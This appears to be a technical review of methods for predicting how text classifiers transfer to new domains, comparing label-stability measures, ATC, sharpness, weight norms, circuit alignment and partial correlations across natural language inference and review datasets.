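The classifiers in this experiment differed much more than training runs normally do. The RoBERTa classifiers varied in batch size, dropout, weight decay and label noise. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay discourages large weights. To add label noise, Ng and colleagues replaced 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels with random ones.

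Label noise alone could produce much of the high tau. A network that memorizes random labels has to learn an irregular rule, which should make it both less accurate on new reviews and more sensitive to small edits. In the first version of their paper, Ng and colleagues state that label noise lowers stability and that they needed it in most of their experiments to get a wide enough range of target accuracies.

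A rough calculation shows that differences in noise level alone could account for much of the observed tau of 0.832. Each category had about 33 RoBERTa classifiers, which make 528 pairs. If each of the three noise levels had 11 classifiers, 363 pairs would differ in noise level. If stability ordered all of these correctly and the other 165 no better than chance, tau would be 363/528, or 0.69. To reach 0.832, tau among classifiers with equal noise would have to be 0.46. The real groups were probably unequal, because only 332 of the 540 classifiers reached the required training loss.

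Other results show that label noise isn't the whole explanation. The convolutional networks for sentiment had no added noise, yet masked-word stability still ranked those trained on the same category better than ATC did (tau of 0.677 versus 0.517). In natural language inference, both types of classifier had label noise, but the best tau within a training genre was 0.581 for convolutional networks and 0.789 for RoBERTa. The inference results fit Ng and colleagues' suggestion that pretraining makes RoBERTa's labels less sensitive to meaning-preserving changes, so the remaining differences in stability are more informative.

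All the sentiment classifiers used the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't show whether stability can rank runs that differ only in seed. Such runs are harder to rank because their accuracies are usually closer together. A researcher could test this with the 100 published BERT runs on MNLI by measuring each run's stability on the HANS sentences and checking whether it predicts accuracy there.

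Ng and colleagues also didn't compare stability with source accuracy. Masked-word stability correlated with the RoBERTa classifiers' accuracy about as strongly on held-out reviews from the training category (tau = 0.838) as on the target. Stability may therefore mostly identify classifiers that are better in every domain, which a developer could already do from source accuracy. To show that stability adds information, a researcher would have to test it on classifiers with equal source accuracy.

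### Different architectures and different targets

Stability was less useful for comparing different architectures. When Ng and colleagues ranked the convolutional networks and RoBERTa classifiers together, tau was 0.588 for masked-word stability and 0.663 for ATC (0.671 in the first version). In natural language inference, ATC also had a higher tau across architectures, at 0.636 compared with at most 0.572 for stability, although stability had the higher tau in the first version.

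The combined figure understates the problem because most pairs in the pool are two convolutional networks. If the pool contained every classifier that reached the required training loss, only 21% to 28% of its pairs matched a convolutional network with a RoBERTa classifier, depending on which version's count is right. From the published tau values, we estimate that stability ordered about 60% to 66% of these mixed pairs correctly, and ATC about 86% to 88%. ATC probably did better partly because it sets its threshold using each classifier's source accuracy, which already reflects much of the difference between a small convolutional network and RoBERTa. A developer choosing between the two should therefore not rely on stability alone.

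Stability also does not reliably predict which new categories a given classifier will do best on. Ng and colleagues ranked nine target categories separately for each classifier. Masked-word stability had an average tau of 0.010 for RoBERTa, no better than chance, and 0.360 for convolutional networks. ATC averaged 0.224 for RoBERTa and 0.539 for convolutional networks. Some other ways of altering text did slightly better than ATC, but none exceeded 0.27 for RoBERTa.

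The best level of stability may differ between categories. A small edit might reasonably change the rating of a review that compares two products in detail, but not the rating of a short complaint. The typical stability of a category's reviews would then be a poor predictor of the classifier's accuracy on them. This difference between categories has no effect when several classifiers label the same reviews.

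### Drug reviews and clinical notes

To test the measure on data less like the training data, Ng and colleagues applied the Amazon classifiers to patients' reviews of medicines on Drugs.com, and their natural language inference classifiers to MedNLI, a dataset based on clinical notes. The table gives tau with the training domains mixed.

| Method | Drug reviews, convolutional | Drug reviews, RoBERTa | Clinical notes, convolutional | Clinical notes, RoBERTa |
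|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, masked words | 0.566 | 0.816 | 0.080 | 0.463 |
| Stability, word edits | 0.567 | 0.715 | 0.110 | 0.540 |
| Stability, back-translation | 0.470 | 0.766 | 0.247 | 0.527 |
| Stability, random replacement | 0.373 | 0.776 | 0.102 | 0.012 |
| ATC | 0.506 | 0.436 | −0.106 | 0.354 |

On drug reviews, masked-word stability ranked the RoBERTa classifiers almost as well as it had on Amazon, but ATC's tau fell from 0.705 to 0.436. Ng and colleagues attribute the drop to poor calibration on unfamiliar text. Stability uses only the predicted labels, so it can still work when the probabilities are unreliable. The drug-review result is the best evidence for preferring stability to ATC on very unfamiliar reviews, although it comes from one dataset and the same RoBERTa classifiers, with their added label noise.

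Transfer was harder to predict on the clinical notes, where none of the methods ranked the convolutional networks well and random replacement was useless for RoBERTa too. Replacing a random word in a clinical note can easily remove the information needed to judge an inference, so the choice of alteration matters more for this task than for sentiment.

### Stable classifiers that are wrong

A classifier that gives every review five stars has a perfect stability of 1. If 60% of the target reviews have five stars, it is 60% accurate, but ranking by stability puts it above a classifier with 75% accuracy and a stability of 0.9. A developer can catch this extreme case by checking how often a classifier predicts each label.

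Ng and colleagues expected the problem to grow with distance from the training data, and tested this in a simulation. They trained 200 small networks, with up to 30% label noise, to classify points as inside or outside a 16-dimensional sphere. All the training points were near one pole. Near that pole, more stable networks were more accurate. About 45 degrees away, tau was close to zero, and beyond that it was negative, so the more stable networks were less accurate. ATC failed in almost the same way. The drug reviews were evidently not far enough from the Amazon reviews to cause such a failure, but a developer can't tell from unlabelled text at what distance it begins.

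A classifier can also be stable because it ignores something important. One that only counts words never changes its label when two words swap places, even if the swap reverses the meaning. Ranking BERT runs by their stability under word swaps could therefore put them in the wrong order on HANS, because the runs that treated sentences as unordered collections of words would rank higher, yet they did worst where the word-overlap shortcut fails.

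One remedy is to also test whether a classifier changes its label when it should, using film reviews that people have rewritten to reverse the sentiment. A constant classifier, which gives every text the same label, would fail this test. But people have to produce these rewrites by hand, and testing on film reviews wouldn't show whether a classifier notices the important words in appliance reviews.

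### Flatness and weight norms

Researchers have also looked for signs of good transfer in a network's weights. One candidate is sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Weights are in a flat region if the loss stays low around them. The idea is that new data shifts the loss surface a little, and a network in a flat region should still have a low loss after the shift.

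Raw sharpness is a flawed measure because, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the sharpness but leaves every output the same. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested versions that correct for such rescaling and found that they still predicted performance on new data poorly. Sharpness did predict it in some narrow settings, such as one type of image network trained with a particular combination of altered images, but the relationship disappeared when all the models were compared together. The paper therefore warns against general claims that flatter solutions generalize better. Sharpness was also a poor predictor for the BERT runs on HANS.

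Other measures use the size of the weights. The Frobenius norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. Ng and colleagues squared each layer's norm and multiplied the results. With either norm, the product's correlations with accuracy were close to zero or negative.

One reason for this is that doubling all the weights and biases in the output layer makes both measures four times as large without changing the network's accuracy. The raw scores double, but every predicted label stays the same.

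Newer results on images are similar. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared many predictors on 48 image classifiers in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* They trained on three of the four styles in the PACS dataset (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested on the fourth. The rank correlation with accuracy on the fourth style was 0.14 for sharpness, 0.21 for a measure based on the Frobenius norm and −0.19 for one based on the spectral norm. The best measure based on the network's complexity reached 0.44.

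Source accuracy had a much higher rank correlation, 0.73, which was also above ATC's 0.58. The result is for images, but it shows why outperforming ATC doesn't establish that a new measure is more useful than source accuracy.

### Circuits and attention patterns

Banerjee and colleagues designed their own predictor around circuits. A circuit is a small set of neurons and connections that carries most of the computation behind one label. They extract a circuit for each label in each source domain, then measure how similar the circuits are on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuit alignment score is

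(mean similarity for the same label) − (mean similarity for different labels).

Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained on both book and appliance reviews. The positive circuits for the two categories have a similarity of 0.8, and the negative circuits have a similarity of 0.7. The positive book circuit has a similarity of 0.3 with the negative appliance circuit, and the positive appliance circuit has a similarity of 0.2 with the negative book circuit. The score is the average same-label similarity minus the average different-label similarity, or 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A high score means that the classifier computes each label in much the same way in both categories and uses different circuits for the two labels.

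On PACS, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with target accuracy without using any target data. But it needs several source domains, because it measures whether the circuits stay the same from one to another. With only one, the rank correlation was between about 0.39 and 0.52 across three image datasets and three ways of comparing circuits. Someone who has only book reviews could try dividing them by genre, but differences between genres may be a poor guide to how the classifier will handle appliance reviews.

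The 48 classifiers combined four architectures, four training methods and three types of regularization. The researchers fixed the random seeds, so, as with neighborhood invariance, the result doesn't show whether the score can help choose between runs with the same settings. According to a footnote, the true accuracies came from a public repository. If they belong to other training runs with the same settings, the correlation shows how well the score predicts transfer for settings, not for individual networks.

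*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) comes closer to addressing the problem of training runs that look alike on source data. It tests whether a Transformer's attention patterns on that data show which of several possible rules it has learned. An attention head is a part of a Transformer that determines how much each position in a text draws on the others. In two settings, models with heads that tracked the nested structure of source examples were more likely to follow a hierarchical rule on unfamiliar examples. Statistics of the attention patterns also predicted the rule followed by models that were not used to develop the predictor.

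However, a quarter of the heads in one group behaved differently on the unfamiliar data, so the attention patterns could indicate which rule a model had learned without showing exactly how it would apply that rule elsewhere. The task also had only a few clearly defined rules, whereas a sentiment classifier may combine thousands of weak cues. Two runs may differ slightly in many of these cues, which would make their differences harder to find.

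*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures to generalize as a significant challenge for methods that study a model's internals. It lists neighborhood invariance as a promising approach, although that measure needs only the labels a classifier produces. A developer can therefore use it on a classifier whose weights are not public.

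## Whether success on one new dataset predicts success on another

A developer may have labelled text from one new domain but not from the one they need. Someone choosing between two classifiers trained on book reviews might want the better one for toy reviews, but have labelled appliance reviews and no labelled toy reviews. Testing on the appliance reviews helps only if the classifier that does better on them also tends to do better on toy reviews. Researchers make the same assumption when they test a model on a single target dataset and call it robust.

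Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined whether success on one new dataset predicts success on another in natural language inference. They tracked accuracy on seven target datasets during fine-tuning and checked which accuracies rose and fell together.

### Partial correlation

Accuracies on two targets usually rise together as a classifier learns its task. This says little about the targets themselves, because source accuracy rises at the same time and, as Miller and colleagues found, often predicts target accuracy well. Boglioni and colleagues removed its influence in three steps:

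1. Measure accuracy on the source and on every target at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
2. For each target, fit a regression that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy. The residual is the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy.
3. Calculate the correlation between the residuals for each pair of targets.

The result is the partial correlation, which is positive if checkpoints that do better than predicted on one target also tend to do better than predicted on the other. Here is an invented example with a classifier trained on book reviews, using straight lines for the predictions. All figures except the residuals are percentages.

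| Checkpoint | Books (source) | Appliances | Predicted | Residual | Tweets | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 77 | 76 | 1 | 65 | 66 | −1 |
| 2 | 84 | 79 | 80 | −1 | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| 3 | 88 | 83 | 84 | −1 | 75 | 78 | −3 |
| 4 | 92 | 89 | 88 | 1 | 85 | 84 | 1 |

The raw correlation between accuracy on appliances and accuracy on tweets is 0.93. Multiplying the two residuals at each checkpoint gives −1, −3, 3 and 1, which sum to zero, so the partial correlation is 0. Once source accuracy is known, accuracy on appliances doesn't help predict accuracy on tweets.

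When one classifier is much stronger than another, a developer can usually identify it from source accuracy, so the raw correlation adds little. The partial correlation matters when the candidates have similar source accuracies. If the residuals are roughly normally distributed, a partial correlation of 0.3 means that the better of two such classifiers on one target is also better on the other about 60% of the time. At 0.6, the figure is about 70%.

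The form of the regression can affect the partial correlation. Suppose accuracy at the four checkpoints is 50, 50, 60 and 80% on one target and 60, 60, 65 and 75% on another. A straight line leaves residuals of 5, −5, −5 and 5 on the first target and half those values on the second, so the partial correlation is 1. A curve could fit both targets exactly, leaving no residuals to correlate. Boglioni and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve. They state in the December 2025 version of their paper that straight lines gave much the same results.

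Success on one new dataset doesn't always predict success on another. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) correlated a geometric property of language models' internal representations with their loss on computer code, which was outside the training distribution. The raw rank correlation was 0.83. It fell to 0.00 after a linear adjustment but was 0.80 after a different one.

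### Seven models and seven targets

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned publicly available language models, OPT (2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion weights) and OLMo2 (7, 13 and 32 billion), on either MNLI or SNLI. The main experiments used only 128 training examples and three runs per model. Others used 64 or 32 examples.

They had the model read both sentences as a question and answer "Yes" for entailment or "No" otherwise, instead of adding a new output layer. They trained only small matrices added to the network, a method called LoRA. Because annotation rules differ between datasets, they removed all neutral pairs. With those pairs removed, random guessing scores 50%.

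Each model's target datasets were the other large dataset (SNLI or MNLI) and six more. SciTail comes from science exams, WNLI tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and RTE is a general inference dataset. The other three, HANS, ANLI and PAWS, are challenge sets. People wrote ANLI to fool earlier models, and PAWS contains sentence pairs with scrambled words.

The table gives mean accuracy in percent for the largest model of each family, at the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy.

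| Test data | OPT 30B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on SNLI | OPT 30B, trained on MNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 96.1 (source) | 98.0 (source) | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 | 89.0 (source) | 87.4 (source) |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 | 50.7 | 68.2 |
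| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 | 48.6 | 66.9 |

An OPT model trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but no better than guessing on PAWS. Comparisons between model families also varied by dataset. The families' accuracies on the source dataset were within 2 points of each other, but OPT led by 16 to 21 points on SciTail and trailed by 12 to 22 on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. Whether OPT appears to transfer better therefore depends on which dataset is used for testing.

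Boglioni and colleagues write that, for every target, at least one model generalizes successfully. This is generous for HANS, where the best mean was 66.7%.

### Changes during training

OPT's accuracy on the targets swung widely and unpredictably from one checkpoint to the next, but OLMo2's did not. *Few shot Fine tuning vs. In context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) had already found such swings in OPT models fine-tuned on RTE and tested on HANS.

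If a model behaves like OPT, its target accuracy depends partly on luck in the choice of checkpoint, much as it does on the random seed. Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy, but one saved slightly earlier might do much better or worse on the target. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting the average target accuracy over several late checkpoints.

The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 was steady, but it reached only 61.2% on MNLI even after training on it, so it had learned little that could vary. The 32-billion-parameter version is a better example because it was both accurate and fairly steady.

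### Partial correlations that change sign

The partial correlations followed no clear pattern. The same two targets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The average over all pairs of targets did not grow with model size and was similar whether the source was MNLI or SNLI. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that the relationship between two targets depends on the model and the training data.

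They also point out that Sun and colleagues (2023), who had earlier compared models' rankings across test sets, controlled for neither source accuracy nor model size. Their own method controls for size by comparing only checkpoints of the same model.

However, checkpoints from the same run are not independent, because each starts from the weights of the one before. Hundreds of them might provide no more information than a handful of separate runs. If the true partial correlation between two targets were 0.3 for every model, and each estimate were based on the equivalent of ten independent checkpoints, about 22% of the estimates would be negative by chance. That is about three of the 14 combinations of model and source dataset. The paper doesn't test whether the sign changes more often than it would by chance.

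With only three runs, a single failed run can also distort the results. OLMo2 32B, trained on MNLI, averaged 81.8% on SNLI with a reported spread of 24.8 points. If the spread is a standard deviation, the numbers would fit two runs near 96% and one near 53%. When a regression pools all three runs and fits the failed one badly, many of that run's checkpoints have residuals of the same sign. The failed run alone may then produce an apparently strong correlation.

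OPT's mean accuracy on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS was between 46% and 53% at every size, close to guessing, which left almost no chance of seeing a relationship with other targets. Of the 21 pairs among the seven targets, 15 include at least one of these three. Changes in how often the model answers "Yes" could produce much of the remaining variation. Answering "Yes" more often raises accuracy on a dataset where most correct answers are "Yes" and lowers it where most are "No". This can make a partial correlation negative even if the model's understanding of the sentences hasn't changed.

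Another possible cause is that some models saw test data during pretraining, which would probably raise accuracy on one target and not the others. *Soft contamination*, which includes experiments on Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, reports that gains from training on test-like data did not typically extend to related benchmarks. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether models had seen the test data, but most of their tests were inconclusive.

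These objections weaken the claim that the sign depends on the model, but they don't support the claim that one target can stand in for another. The large differences between OPT and OLMo2 on SciTail and PAWS don't depend on any regression. Also, among the 100 independent BERT runs on MNLI, which had nearly equal source accuracy, the cluster that did worse on HANS's word-overlap examples did better on some of its other examples.

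### Evidence from reviews

Challenge sets target different weaknesses, so there is little reason to expect accuracy on one to correlate with accuracy on another. Reviews of different products have more in common, and a classifier that learns to handle phrases like "not as good as I hoped" should do better on reviews of both appliances and toys. Boglioni and colleagues tested only natural language inference, citing a lack of suitable test sets for other tasks, although Amazon reviews cover dozens of product categories and could be used to test sentiment classifiers.

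The evidence from review datasets is indirect and mixed. In the WILDS experiment, training on four product categories instead of books alone improved accuracy on 20 of 23 unseen categories. A developer who had tested both classifiers on any of those 20 would have chosen the more accurate one for most of the other categories. But the experiment compared only two classifiers, and they had different training data.

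Moreo's accuracy figures are less consistent. Among the three models trained on Yelp, RoBERTa lost the least accuracy on IMDb but the most on Rotten Tomatoes, and BERT did the opposite. The order also reversed between the two target datasets for models trained on IMDb, but not for those trained on Rotten Tomatoes. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

In BOSS, ordinary fine-tuning and four of the five robustness methods had source accuracies within 1.5 points of each other, so a plain correlation across them roughly approximates a partial correlation that controls for source accuracy. Across these five classifiers, the correlation was −0.37 between DynaSent and SemEval, −0.09 between DynaSent and SST, and −0.16 between SemEval and SST. Five classifiers are too few to distinguish any of these values from zero or from a moderate positive correlation. The target datasets also define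 "neutral" differently, a problem largely avoided by comparing product categories labeled with star ratings.

### An experiment that would decide

To test whether success on one new dataset predicts success on another, a researcher could adapt the design that Ng and colleagues used for Amazon reviews, training on each of ten categories and testing on the other nine. It would be better to fine-tune one pretrained model 50 times per category, changing only the seed, and to keep only the final checkpoint of each run so that the results are independent.

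For each source category, the nine targets make 36 pairs. With 50 runs, a partial correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.15, small enough to distinguish 0.5 from no relationship. Repeating the experiment with a second pretrained model would show whether the sign of the correlation depends on the model. The test sets should contain equal numbers of each star rating. Otherwise, a run that predicts five stars more often would score higher on every category with many five-star reviews, and scores on those categories would seem correlated.

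Large test sets are essential here. Suppose the real residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and two runs disagree on 10% of reviews. With 1,000 test reviews per category, chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and a true partial correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.2. With 50,000 reviews, it would appear as 0.58. Noise in the source accuracy can instead create a partial correlation where none exists, because the regression then removes only part of the influence that the targets share.

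### Choosing several targets

Research programs that used different tests had arrived at different recommendations, so *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* collected 172 pairs of training and target datasets. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) question whether such tests reveal the failures that matter in practice, and compare the test results with known shortcuts in question answering. If a shortcut works on both the training and target datasets, testing on that target can't expose it.

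Even one dataset can contain groups of texts on which classifiers rank differently. *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations* (2025) searched standard target datasets for subsets on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the dataset, even though accuracy on the whole dataset rose with source accuracy. Such a search can also pick up chance patterns, so it is important to check the subsets on models not used in the search.

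Testing on several targets is more informative when results on them are less correlated. Suppose a new training method improves target accuracy by 1 point on average, but the gain varies between targets with a standard deviation of 2 points. On a single target chosen at random, the method would seem harmful 31% of the time. Averaging over seven targets reduces this to 9% if the gains are independent, but only to 25% if the gains on each pair of targets have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, an average over seven targets is less reliable than an average over two independent ones, so adding a different kind of text may help more than adding several similar product categories.
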